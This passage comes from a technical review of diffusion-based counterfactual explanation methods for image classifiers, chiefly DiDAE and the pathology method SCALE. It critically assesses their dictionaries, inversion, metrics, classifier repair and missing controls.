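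*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the image generator instead of using a separate one, and lets the user switch named concepts on and off in the generator. This suits someone designing a new classifier more than someone who has to explain an existing one.

DiDAE doesn't search for the smallest change that works. It records the lowest and highest value of every coefficient in a validation set, $z_k^{\min}$ and $z_k^{\max}$, and moves the coefficient all the way to the limit on the side that favours the requested class. A separate test shows whether this is far enough. The change that would land exactly on the stand-in's boundary is

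$$\delta_k^\star = -\frac{s(v)}{w^\top p_k}$$

and the edit crosses the boundary if $|z_k' - z_k| \ge |\delta_k^\star|$. This is the same quantity as the single-atom edit $t/a_k$ from the search over pixel codes. The convex search stops there, but DiDAE continues to the limit. When the job is to explain one image, DiDAE decodes the edit whether or not it passes the test. The test serves as a filter only when DiDAE ranks all the atoms of a dictionary by their effect on a classifier.

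The earlier worked example shows how an edit can fail to cross the boundary when coefficients must stay within their validation-set ranges. Let the representation $(1.2, 1.6, 0.3, 0.4)$ have the code $(2, 0.5)$ and a score of $-1$. The score changes by $-1$ per unit of $p_1$ and by $2$ per unit of $p_2$. Suppose the first coefficient ranges from 1.2 to 3 in the validation set and the second from 0 to 0.8. Lowering the first coefficient to 1.2 changes it by 0.8, but reaching the boundary takes a change of 1, so the score ends at $-0.2$. Raising the second to 0.8 changes it by 0.3, but reaching the boundary takes a change of 0.5, so the score ends at $-0.4$.

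A pair edit makes both changes together:

$$v' = v + (z_a^{\min} - z_a)\, p_a + (z_b^{\max} - z_b)\, p_b$$

In the example this brings the score to $0.4$. Pair edits matter mostly for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, where changing a single coefficient within its range often can't move an image across the boundary. A pair edit is easy to read as a replacement ("less rock, more grass"), but its success doesn't show whether both changes were necessary. Bender, Kunz and colleagues used pair edits to rank atoms on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied surroundings. On ImageNet they used only single-atom edits so that each counterfactual would change one named concept.

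Going to the limit deliberately gives up closeness to the original image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues argue that distance scores favor edits that spread many small changes over the image, while a reader learns more from one clear change. Their argument is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know which image features a classifier uses, but less so for someone who wants to know how close a particular image was to the other class.

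Limits set at the minimum and maximum each depend on the single most extreme image in the validation set, and they tend to widen as the set grows. Percentiles would be steadier. As with pixel codes, separate limits don't rule out odd combinations.

### Turning the representation back into an image

DiDAE's decoder is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. For training, Bender, Kunz and colleagues mix an image with random noise $\epsilon$ and ask the network to predict that noise from the mixture, the noise level $t$ and the representation:

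$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \Phi(x)) - \epsilon \big\rVert_2^2, \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. Training adjusts the decoder's parameters $\theta$ and keeps the encoder frozen. Ordinary diffusion autoencoders train the two together, which produces a new representation that no existing model uses. With a frozen encoder, an edit to the representation changes what the existing model computes. The decoder is specific to a type of image, so one decoder for faces can be used with any number of face classifiers.

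From fresh noise, the decoder would generate an arbitrary face with the edited properties. A counterfactual has to show the same face, so DiDAE has to find the noise from which the decoder reproduces the original. This step is called inversion, and DiDAE supports two methods for it.

DDIM inversion runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards, from the image to a single noise image. Each step is an approximation, and the errors accumulate into a slightly smoothed picture that has lost fine detail. Edit-friendly DDPM inversion avoids this. It creates a noisy copy of the image at every noise level, then records what the decoder would have had to add at each step to get from one copy to the next:

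$$n_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_t(x_t, v)}{\sigma_t}$$

In this formula $\mu_t$ is the decoder's prediction for the next, less noisy image and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random part. To produce the counterfactual, the decoder replays the recorded noise with the edited representation:

$$x'_{t-1} = \mu_t(x'_t, v') + \sigma_t\, n_t$$

If $v' = v$, this returns the original image, apart from rounding errors. If $v'$ is edited, the recorded noise preserves the original's pose, layout and texture, while $v'$ introduces the change. Bender, Kunz and colleagues observed this separation, but no theorem guarantees it.

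An edit can also fail to flip the prediction because it barely changes the image. With the ImageNet decoder, the fully inverted noise contains almost the whole picture, so the edit has little effect on the output. A user who sees no flip might then wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't respond to the atom. Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore exaggerate the effect of the representation by a factor of 2 on ImageNet and NICO++. Starting from a less complete inversion also lets the edit through, but it preserves less of the original. Either way, it is worth encoding the finished counterfactual again to check that the intended coefficient has moved.

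Finally, the real classifier classifies the decoded image. Only this step tests whether the counterfactual is valid, since both the stand-in and the decoder may be wrong. No step computes a gradient, and DiDAE can reuse one inversion for every atom it edits in an image.

### Three ways to obtain the atoms

DiDAE accepts any set of directions, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues tried three kinds. The first requires annotations, for example a table that records for every face whether the person is blond and whether the person is male. If $V$ contains the centred representations, one per row, and $S$ the annotations, orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for perpendicular atoms whose coefficients match the annotations:

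$$\min_P \; \lVert VP - S \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^\top P = I$$

Bender, Kunz and colleagues take the singular value decomposition $V^\top S = A \Sigma B^\top$ and set $P = AB^\top$. This generally isn't the optimum when there are fewer atoms than dimensions, although they call it that. The formula maximises the total covariance between coefficients and annotations, which favours directions in which the representations vary a lot. For example, a representation might have two independent entries with variances 100 and 1, and an annotation might equal 0.1 times the first entry plus the second. The formula then returns an atom almost parallel to the first entry, with a mean squared error of about 81, while an atom along the second entry has an error of 1. The atoms may still be useful, but a user should check on held-out images how well each coefficient predicts its annotation.

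When there are no annotations, the singular vectors of $V$ can serve as atoms. These are the principal components of the representations, and as described earlier, they capture the directions of greatest variance, whether or not those directions are meaningful. On Square, a synthetic set of images with a small grey square on a grey background, they recovered the brightness of the square and of the background but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions together.

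A sparse autoencoder also needs no annotations, and it can have more atoms than the representation has dimensions. Bender, Kunz and colleagues trained some themselves and took another, with 6,144 atoms for CLIP, from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025). Zaigrajew and colleagues report over 120 validated concepts but warn that not every atom matches a simple concept. Because the atoms overlap, changing one coefficient doesn't change just one independent property, and re-encoding the result may show that other coefficients have changed too.

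The kind of dictionary differs from one experiment to the next, so a result for one kind is not automatically evidence for another:

| Images | Encoder | Dictionary | Atoms | Results that rest on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | ResNet-18 trained on the true factors | Procrustes; singular vectors in one comparison | 4 | Quality scores, correction |
| CelebA-Blond | CLIP | Procrustes | 2 | Quality scores, correction |
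| Camelyon17 | PLIP, a CLIP-like model for pathology | Sparse autoencoder | 1,024, of which 2 edited | Quality scores, correction |
| Sparse Numbers | ResNet-18 trained on the true numbers | Sparse autoencoder | 1,000 | Removing single atoms, ranking, correction |
| NICO++, ImageNet | CLIP | Public sparse autoencoder | 6,144 | Ranking, correction |

On CelebA-Blond, the two atoms are "blond" and "male", the class and the misleading cue that the classifier had learned. The high scores show that DiDAE can render a known concept, but they are little evidence that it can find an unknown one. Of the three data sets with quality scores, only Camelyon17 tests a sparse dictionary, and even there DiDAE edits only the two atoms with the largest weights in the stand-in.

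The Sparse Numbers dataset provides the cleanest demonstration of a sparse dictionary. Each of its 12,500 images shows one to eight numbers, four on average, drawn from a thousand possible three-digit numbers. The encoder has to represent all thousand in 512 dimensions, so they are in superposition. When Bender, Kunz and colleagues set one coefficient of the sparse autoencoder to zero and decoded the result, the corresponding number disappeared and the neighbouring numbers stayed.

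However, they kept a pair of images only if re-encoding showed that exactly the chosen atom had switched off, and they don't report how many pairs failed. They had also trained the encoder to predict the numbers, so that each number would have its own direction. The demonstration therefore shows that clean single-atom edits are possible, but not how often they happen. It is consistent with experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders of this size often learned atoms that pointed in the wrong direction.

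### Measuring flips and repairs

For the quality scores, Bender, Kunz and colleagues built classifiers with a known flaw. In Square, the task is to judge the brightness of the small square, but the background brightness also indicates the correct answer in 98% of the training images. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and sex indicates the answer in the same share of training images. In Camelyon17, the task is to recognise tumours in tissue images, but all the tumour images in the training set come from a different hospital than the healthy ones and are stained differently. The explained classifier is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network that takes pixels as input and has no connection to the encoder.

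A plain count of flipped predictions would reward adversarial noise. The non-adversarial flip rate therefore counts a flip only if it also works on a second classifier, trained separately to imitate the first:

$$\text{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x_i') = y_i'\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[h_{\text{sur}}(x_i') = y_i'\big]$$

Here $h_{\text{sur}}$ is the imitation and $N$ is the number of original images. Each method gets two attempts per image, and $x_i'$ is the attempt for which $h$ has higher confidence in the requested class. Noise that exploits $h$'s particular weights will usually fail on $h_{\text{sur}}$, although noise that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass.

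The other main score, Gain, measures whether the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. It relies on counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) developed further in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. A teacher looks at each counterfactual that flipped the prediction and decides whether the property that defines the class has really changed. Suppose a counterfactual meant to turn "blond" into "not blond" shows a man with blond hair. The flawed classifier now predicts "not blond", but the teacher sees that the hair hasn't changed. The image goes into the training set with its original label, "blond", and the classifier trains a little longer on the enlarged set.

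Gain is the share of the missing accuracy that this recovers:

$$\text{Gain} = 100 \cdot \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A$ is the accuracy averaged over all combinations of class and misleading cue, so blond men count as much as blond women. On NICO++, for example, the repair raised $A$ from 57% to 64%, which recovers 7 of the missing 43 points and gives a Gain of 16.3. A negative Gain means that the repair lowered $A$. In most of the tests, the teacher was a classifier trained without the misleading cue rather than a person.

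### DiDAE against gradient search

The strongest competitor is SCE, the "smooth counterfactual explorer" that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. SCE follows the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model instead of using a dictionary. The diffusion model filters out changes that lead away from realistic images, but the classifier's output also fluctuates erratically among realistic images, and a gradient search will exploit these fluctuations or get stuck in them. SCE therefore follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier. It also restores image regions that don't need to change and, when it looks for a second counterfactual, blocks the changes made in the first.

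Bender, Herrmann and colleagues removed each measure in turn on Square and found that both mattered. Without smoothing, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%. Without the diffusion model, the share of flips that carried over to a second classifier fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. But the search is slow, because every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole generator.

The October comparison gives these results, with standard deviations over repeated runs of the whole pipeline:

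| Images | Method | Runs | Non-adversarial flip rate | Gain | Counterfactuals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | SCE | 4 | 92.1 ± 5.0 | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Square | DiDAE | 4 | 81.9 ± 6.4 | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 47.8 |
| CelebA-Blond | SCE | 1 | 96.5 | 23.4 | 0.02 |
| CelebA-Blond | DiDAE | 4 | 58.9 ± 1.3 | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 14.3 |
| Camelyon17 | SCE | 1 | 43.0 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
| Camelyon17 | DiDAE | 4 | 58.3 ± 9.9 | 35.0 ± 10.0 | 0.35 |

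DiDAE is clearly faster than SCE. A thousand face counterfactuals would take DiDAE a little over a minute and SCE about 14 hours. On Camelyon17, DiDAE is only about 17 times faster than SCE, and FastDiME, another gradient method, is slightly faster than DiDAE (0.43 per second), though its Gain is only 15.3. These speeds exclude training the generator, which every method in the comparison needs.

The quality results are mixed. SCE is clearly better on Square. It restricts changes to a region of the image, which suits a task where the square and background occupy separate regions. On CelebA-Blond, SCE flips far more predictions, but DiDAE repairs the classifier better. Bender, Kunz and colleagues explain DiDAE's low flip rate by the classifier's reliance on two cues. If DiDAE changes only the hair, the person's sex still indicates the old class, and whether the prediction flips is close to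 chance. A failed flip then shows that the edited atom alone doesn't determine the prediction. In sixteen randomly drawn faces, they also found that SCE often flipped the prediction by painting masks and textures onto the faces, whereas DiDAE's edits looked photographic. They judged realism themselves and name a blinded study with human judges as future work.

Each real-image comparison uses only one run each of SCE, DiME and ACE, all gradient methods, because a single run on such images takes days of computing time. DiDAE's advantage in Gain on Camelyon17 is only slightly larger than its own standard deviation, so a few more runs of SCE could change the order. The lead on CelebA-Blond is firmer, at 12 points with a standard deviation of 2.3, but it is unknown how much SCE's results on faces vary between runs.

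Editing along an atom has a clear advantage over moving straight towards the boundary. An ordinary diffusion autoencoder (DAE) moves straight towards the boundary, by the shortest route in its representation. Like the L2 search over pixel codes, it changes everything that affects the score, here hair colour, make-up and sex together. DAE's two attempts for each image gave the same result, while DiDAE's two attempts changed different properties.

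### What the result depends on

Bender and Morik (2026) presented a first version of DiDAE, without limits taken from data, in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* in January. To inspect an atom, it flipped the sign of the coefficient ($z_k' = -z_k$). To explain a classifier, and for all the measured results, it moved the representation by $2\delta_k^\star$ along the atom, which puts the stand-in's score on the other side of the boundary at the same distance.

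Both rules fail for some inputs. Reflection barely changes a coefficient that is close to zero, so it can't add an atom that the image lacks, and an image with a sparse code lacks nearly all atoms. The second rule makes too large a change when an atom has little effect on the score. If the score is $-1$ and each unit of the atom adds 0.01, the rule adds 200 units. Using a limit from observed data fixes both problems.

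Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared the limit from the data with fixed factors $l$, where $z_k' = (1 - l)\, z_k$. A factor of 1 removes the atom and a factor of 2 reflects it. On CelebA-Blond, factors up to 1 barely changed the image and factors of 5 and above produced unrealistic faces, while the limit from the data avoided both problems. The comparison consists of example images without scores, made with the weaker DDIM inversion, and a well-chosen factor between 1 and 5 might have worked just as well on faces. Using the limit from the data still removes the need to choose a factor.

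The October version also added sparse autoencoders and the edit-friendly inversion. In January, SCE had a higher Gain than DiDAE on both data sets used to test the two methods, with 88.8 against 82.6 on Square and 23.4 against 20.4 on CelebA-Blond. Much of the later improvement on faces seems to come from the inversion. In a single run on CelebA-Blond, DiDAE reached a Gain of 32.7 with the edit-friendly inversion but only 21.3 with DDIM, which is below SCE's 23.4. On Square, DDIM did better, with 88.6 against 79.2, so it makes sense to try both when applying DiDAE to a new type of image.

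### Repairing classifiers with atom edits

Every counterfactual belongs to an atom, so a teacher can judge atoms instead of images. For each atom, the teacher looks at one sheet of before-and-after pairs and decides whether the atom represents the class or a misleading cue. That decision applies to every counterfactual made with the atom, for every classifier under study. On Square, judging atoms worked as well as judging each image, with a Gain of 80.1 against 79.2. On CelebA-Blond, it lowered the Gain from 32.7 to 20.9, because the directions there are less cleanly separated and the teacher accepts or rejects a whole group of counterfactuals at once.

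Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared the repair with four established methods. GroupDRO and DFR give more weight to rare combinations of class and cue, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC suppress an annotated direction inside the classifier.

| Gain on | DiDAE | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80.1 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 20.8 | 2.0 |
| NICO++ | 16.3 | 10.7 | −5.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

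They stress that DiDAE achieves this without labels for the misleading cue. For Square this is only partly true. The repair step uses no such labels, but the annotations behind the Procrustes atoms include the background brightness, and the encoder had also learned to predict it. Singular vectors need no annotations of their own and gave a Gain of 78.2, but they relied on the same encoder. The NICO++ result is better evidence for the claim because the public dictionary is unrelated to the task, although the baseline figures come from an earlier study.

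The repair with sparse atoms chosen by the ranking also raised average group accuracy from 74% to 87% on Sparse Numbers. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars on ImageNet, it raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

Repair with counterfactuals achieved a higher Gain than the simpler method of deleting the misleading direction from the representation and retraining a linear classifier on what remains. On the same kind of classifier, the Gain was 84.7 versus 53.4 on Square and 70.6 versus 22.6 on CelebA-Blond. Bender, Kunz and colleagues attribute the gap to large encoders storing the same concept in several directions. Deleting one direction leaves the others in place, while a decoded image changes the concept in all of them at once. An atom can therefore have the right meaning and still contain only part of the encoder's information about a concept.

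### Why ImageNet edits change the whole scene

DiDAE works less well on ImageNet than on faces. Many edits that cross the stand-in's boundary do not flip the real classifier once decoded, and the edits that do flip it are often far from minimal. In the freight-car task, raising an atom for railway tracks was meant to add rails beneath the same carriage, but it frequently produced a different scene with a view along the tracks, sometimes with no carriage.

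Bender, Kunz and colleagues suspect that the data is the cause. Faces that all look towards the camera form one connected family, so a straight move in the representation passes from one plausible face to another. Photographs of trains fall into many separate groups, such as close-ups, distant views and empty tracks. A flip may therefore require the decoder to jump from one group to another, which changes the whole composition. They say they haven't tested this.

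Another of their experiments gives some support to the explanation about disconnected groups. ImageNet needed a different type of decoder from the one used for faces, and that could have caused the recomposed scenes. But when they trained a smaller decoder of the ImageNet type on faces, its edits were about as sparse as the usual decoder's (64.0 against 61.2 on the score for concise changes), so the decoder type alone doesn't seem to be the cause. The atom might be, though, because its counterfactuals suggest that it represents the view along a receding track rather than the rails themselves. In that case, editing it should change the composition. The experiments so far don't distinguish this explanation from the one about disconnected groups.

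## A worked case from cancer pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue. A scan of one slice, called a whole-slide image, can have billions of pixels, and the features that matter are often patterns spread across the tissue. A heat map of the regions that influenced a classifier may therefore highlight nearly the whole slide without showing which feature the classifier responded to.

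In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) instead redraw parts of the slide and run the classifier again. Their method has the same main components as DiDAE (a frozen encoder, a dictionary and a diffusion decoder), but it moves a tissue tile's whole code towards a typical one, whereas DiDAE changes one or two atoms.

### From the slide to an atom

SCALE cuts each slide into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, about an eighth of a millimetre on each side. An encoder trained on pathology images, UNI2-h, turns every tile into a representation $v_i$ of 1,536 numbers. The classifier gives each tile an attention weight $a_i$, with all weights adding up to one, and computes the weighted average

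$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

A final layer turns $h$ into class probabilities. Qin and colleagues trained one such classifier for each task. Four distinguish normal tissue from tumours of the breast, colon, kidney and lung. A fifth predicts whether a head-and-neck tumour is positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), and a sixth sorts prostate cancers by Gleason pattern, a scale on which higher numbers mean more disordered glands.

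All six tasks share one sparse autoencoder with 12,288 atoms. It was trained on 141.1 million tiles from 10,484 slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive, covering 32 groups of cancers. It uses ReLU and an L1 penalty. In synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the atoms of this type of autoencoder often pointed in the wrong directions. Qin and colleagues do not report how well their autoencoder reconstructs the representations or whether the reconstructions change any predictions. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, by Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, reports both checks on a similar dictionary for another encoder. With 30 active atoms per tile, that dictionary explained over 80% of the variance, and using its reconstructions hardly changed the classifiers' output probabilities.

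To choose an atom, SCALE computes how much of each atom a slide contains, weighting the tiles by the classifier's attention:

$$q_j = \sum_i a_i z_{ij}$$

It averages $q_j$ over the training slides of each class and picks the atom whose average rises most from the original class to the requested one. This measures association and does not test whether the classifier responds to the atom. It also favours atoms that occur in large amounts. An atom whose average rises from 5 to 6 is chosen over one that rises from 0 to 0.8, even if the smaller difference separates the classes more reliably. To rank atoms for DiDAE, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* instead starts from a lasso regression that predicts the classifier's output from the atoms.

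The atom with the strongest association may also represent how a laboratory prepared the slides. Kim and colleagues found five atoms in their dictionary that represented tissue folds. They then trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds occurred with normal tissue, and tested it on data in which folds occurred with tumours. The classifier found only 61% of the tumours, but 95% after they set the fold atoms to zero. An association score could easily select such an atom, and an edit along it would flip the prediction.

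### Steering towards a prototype

SCALE next looks up the ten training tiles that contain the most of the chosen atom and averages their complete codes. Qin and colleagues call this average code, $\bar z$, the atom's prototype. (In the 2021 paper on digits, a prototype was an atom.) Two interpolations then change the representation of a tile:

$$z' = (1 - s)\, z + s\, \bar z, \qquad v' = (1 - \beta)\, v + \beta\, (P z' + b)$$

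The steering strength $s$ is 0.9 by default, so the new code consists almost entirely of the prototype. The mixing coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, so only a tenth of the decoded result enters the final representation. Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$v' = v + \beta s\, P(\bar z - z) - \beta r$$

where $r = v - Pz - b$ is the residual. With the default settings, the tile moves only 9% of the way towards the prototype and keeps nine tenths of its residual. Such a small step can still have a large effect, probably because the prototype is extreme. It comes from the ten strongest tiles among 141 million, so 9% of its amount may be as much as an ordinary tile with that feature contains.

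Qin and colleagues move the whole code because a tissue pattern may depend on several atoms together. When they changed only the chosen atom, the images often showed unintended changes or visible artefacts. This is probably because a large amount of one atom, without the atoms that normally accompany it, gives a representation unlike any the decoder was trained on. The prototype is an average of real codes, so it includes those accompanying atoms.

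They do not report how far they raised the single atom or how often the result was bad. Kim and colleagues had more success with single atoms. When they raised one atom step by step and held the others fixed, their decoder generated tissue with, for example, more and more lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), and pathologists confirmed that the changes were recognisable. The two projects used different encoders, dictionaries and decoders, so it is unclear which difference matters. It makes sense to try single-atom edits first, because they are easier to interpret, and to use prototypes if the images break down.

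Prototype steering makes it harder to tell what caused a flip. In the earlier worked example, the code is $(2, 0.5)$ and the score is $-1$. Each unit of $p_1$ lowers the score by 1, and each unit of $p_2$ raises it by 2. Suppose $p_1$ is the chosen atom because it is more common in the requested class, and tiles with a lot of $p_1$ also contain a lot of $p_2$, so the prototype is $(4, 8)$. The default settings move the code to $(2.18, 1.175)$ and raise the score to 0.17. The prediction flips and $p_1$ is reported as the explanation, although adding $p_1$ lowered the score by 0.18 and the whole increase came from $p_2$. Listing the largest entries of $\bar z - z$ next to the chosen atom would at least show readers what else changed.

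### Drawing the new tissue

The decoder is a diffusion model that Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *PixCell*, trained to draw tissue from UNI2-h representations. It draws a window of four by four tiles at a time, so SCALE covers larger areas in steps:

1. Rank the tiles by the classifier's attention and select as many as the editing budget allows.
2. Place a window so that selected tiles lie in its central two-by-two block, and steer the representations of those tiles.
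3. Draw the window. The new picture replaces the central block, while the tiles around it become a blend of 10% new and 90% existing picture.
4. Move to the next overlapping window, starting from the updated picture, until every selected tile has been in a centre.
5. Encode the new tiles with UNI2-h and run the same classifier on the slide.

Starting each window from the updated picture prevents most visible seams. With 48 selected tiles in a square of 64, the extra brightness jump at window borders was 3.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 18.9 when each window started from the original picture. Pixels still changed by 49 on average, almost a fifth of the scale, so these counterfactuals are not close to the original in pixels. The decoder also redraws any unselected tiles in a central block from their original representations, so the redrawn area can be larger than the percentage of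 edited tissue suggests.

### How much tissue had to change

Qin and colleagues tested nine directions of change on 134 slides from 101 cases, none of which they had used to train the dictionary. They edited a growing share of each slide's tissue, starting with the tiles that had the most attention. All nine directions moved the prediction towards the requested class, but at very different rates:

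| Requested change | Tiles edited | Probability of the requested class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, pattern 4 to pattern 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | about 6% | near 1.0 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | about 25% | near 1.0 |
| Breast, normal to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Lung, normal to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Head and neck, HPV-positive to negative | 50% | near 1.0 |
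| Head and neck, HPV-negative to positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

The remaining two directions, from prostate patterns 1–3 to pattern 4 and to pattern 5, rose more gradually. With 134 slides for nine directions, each result is based on about 15 slides, or a few more if some slides were used twice.

The last row of the table shows the most informative failure. The probability passed 0.5 only after SCALE had edited half of the tissue, and it was still near 0.7 when every tile had changed. The chosen prototype therefore seems to contain only part of what this classifier uses as a sign of HPV, or the 9% step is too short for this task. This tissue pattern alone would be an incomplete explanation of an HPV-positive prediction.

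Qin and colleagues also varied only the steering strength $s$ in one region of kidney tissue with 16 edited tiles. Raising $s$ from 0 to 0.4 increased the tumour probability from 0.021 to 0.999 and the average amount of the chosen atom in the redrawn tiles from 0 to 2.29. Raising $s$ further to 1 nearly tripled that amount, to 6.33, but the probability was already close to its maximum. The default of 0.9 is more than twice the strength this region needed, so the resulting picture shows a larger change than the one that flips the prediction.

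They then kept the strength fixed and edited more tiles in the same region. Editing 20% of the tissue raised the probability from 0.013 to above 0.999. Because nothing else varied, these two tests are the paper's best evidence that the steering itself moves the prediction, but they cover only one region. It is also unclear whether the starting value of 0.021 comes from the original picture or from tiles redrawn without steering. If the tiles were redrawn, the result would also show that redrawing alone has little effect there.

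### The review by pathologists

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, warns that synthetic counterfactuals can contain artefacts or unrealistic textures and need expert review. Qin and colleagues asked six board-certified pathologists to judge 30 cases from the HPV, prostate and colon tasks without knowing which method had produced each image. Two pathologists judged each case, which gave 60 judgements on each of two questions.

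The pathologists rated the plausibility of SCALE's image against two alternatives, one made by changing a single atom and one drawn in independent windows. SCALE received the highest rating in 55 of 60 judgements (91.7%), and neither alternative ever won outright. Qin and colleagues had already found that single-atom edits often produced artefacts and that independent windows left visible seams, so the result shows that SCALE's images look better than images with known defects. They conclude that experts "accept" the images as realistic, but they did not make the comparison with real tissue of the requested class that this conclusion would require.

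To assess target consistency, the pathologists chose whether SCALE's image or the unedited source image better fitted the requested class. They chose SCALE's image in 58 of 60 judgements (96.7%). The source image came from the other class, so even a weak edit in the right direction could be enough for pathologists to prefer SCALE's image. The edit also copies features from tiles rich in an atom that SCALE had selected for its association with the requested class. The result is good evidence that the dictionary and decoder can produce recognisable tissue changes, but the classifier played no part in the judgements, so the result is not evidence about it.

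### The missing control

The claim that the classifier relies on the displayed tissue pattern needs a control with an unrelated atom. SCALE would steer the same tiles equally far towards the prototype of an atom associated with neither class, then draw and score them in the same way. The paper doesn't include this control. Its comparisons with random tiles change only where the edit is made, and its other baselines change the drawing method or the number of atoms edited.

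Without this control, the flips have at least two explanations. The classifier may respond to the particular pattern or to any strong change in its most important tiles. The results in the table are compatible with both, although the second fits less well with directions that required editing half of the tissue.

An experiment by Singhal and Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, shows that a flip rate can be misleading without a control. They generated pairs of breast-tissue images that were meant to differ in only one property and tested classifiers that predict a cancer's molecular subtype. For the classifier built on UNI2-h, SCALE's encoder, enlarging the cell nuclei changed the predicted subtype in 36.3% of comparisons. Changing the brightness of the stain, which should not matter, changed it in 35.1%, so the result for nuclear size does not by itself show that the classifier relies on that property.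 Rotating the image changed 15.4% of predictions.

This also weakens a claim by Qin and colleagues, who report that normalising the colours made no meaningful difference to their results and suggest that UNI2-h is robust to staining. Singhal and Rai's classifier used single tiles and had to choose among four subtypes, so a whole-slide classifier may be less sensitive to staining, but the encoder clearly does not remove the stain's influence.

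SCALE's final scoring step is not fully independent either. The decoder learned to generate images from UNI2-h representations, and the classifier scores the new images using their UNI2-h representations. A trace of the edit that UNI2-h detects but a pathologist cannot see could therefore pass through the image to the classifier. Yellapragada and colleagues also trained the decoder on patches from 11,766 diagnostic slides in TCGA, the source of all of SCALE's slides. The dictionary and the classifiers were not trained on the test slides, but the decoder probably was. Scoring the finished images with a classifier built on a different encoder would show whether the change can be detected without UNI2-h.

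### A flip after 1% of the tissue

In the prostate example, the probability was above 0.9 after about 1% of the tiles were edited, which suggests that a tiny area can decide the diagnosis. An average slide in this collection has about 13,500 tiles, so 1% is about 135 tiles, or roughly two square millimetres. Such sensitivity would be correct for a classifier that should report the worst pattern anywhere on the slide. The paper does not explain how slides with more than one pattern were labelled for training.

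SCALE edits the tiles with the most attention first, so a small edited area can also account for much of the classifier's input. If the top 1% of tiles held 60% of the attention, editing them would change 60% of the average $h$. The new tissue can also receive more attention than the old, because the classifier recomputes the weights. By contrast, Singhal and Rai's survival classifier for UNI2-h gave 16 tiles equal weight, and changing one of them moved fewer than 0.5% of predictions across the threshold. Reporting the share of attention on the edited tiles would therefore be more useful than reporting the share of tissue.

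Some slides may also have been close to the classifier's decision boundary before editing. In their tests on smaller regions, Qin and colleagues kept only regions that the classifier had labelled correctly, but they describe no such filter for whole slides. If the classifier already gave a pattern 4 slide a high probability of being pattern 5, the slide would need almost no editing.

The classifier may be reacting to something the decoder adds. Redrawing the same 1% of tiles without steering would test for this, and so would replacing them with real pattern 5 tiles from another slide, which needs no decoder. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024) builds slide counterfactuals from existing tissue in this way. Its tests showed that detectors of breast-cancer metastases could miss small tumours and be misled by tissue without tumour.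 Attention maps also often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction. If real pattern 5 tissue flipped the prostate classifier as readily as the drawn tissue did, the 1% result would be much more convincing.

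## Finding out what the atoms mean

An explanation such as "less rock, more grass" depends on someone having worked out that one atom stands for rock and another for grass, because a dictionary contains only unlabeled directions. If a label is wrong, the counterfactual can still be valid and look convincing even though the explanation is false.

### Reading an atom from images

In pixel space, an atom is an image, so a user can display it. The atom is best shown added to the base in an amount found in real inputs, because that is how it appears in a rebuilt input. The display shows exactly what an edit changes, but not which part of the change affects the classifier. In the earlier worked example, the atom $p_2 = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)$ raises the score by 2 per unit. Its fourth pixel is the brightest, but the third accounts for 1.68 of the 2 points because the classifier gives it seven times the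 weight of the fourth. For a linear classifier, multiplying each pixel of the atom by its weight and displaying the products would show how much each pixel contributes.

An atom learned from representations is a list of hundreds of numbers that nobody can read. To interpret it, researchers usually find the images in which it is most active and look for what they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) did this for CLIP and for DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions, using an autoencoder with 24,576 atoms for each. One CLIP atom was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. One DINOv2 atom was also active on Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs in which it was most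 active showed lamps.

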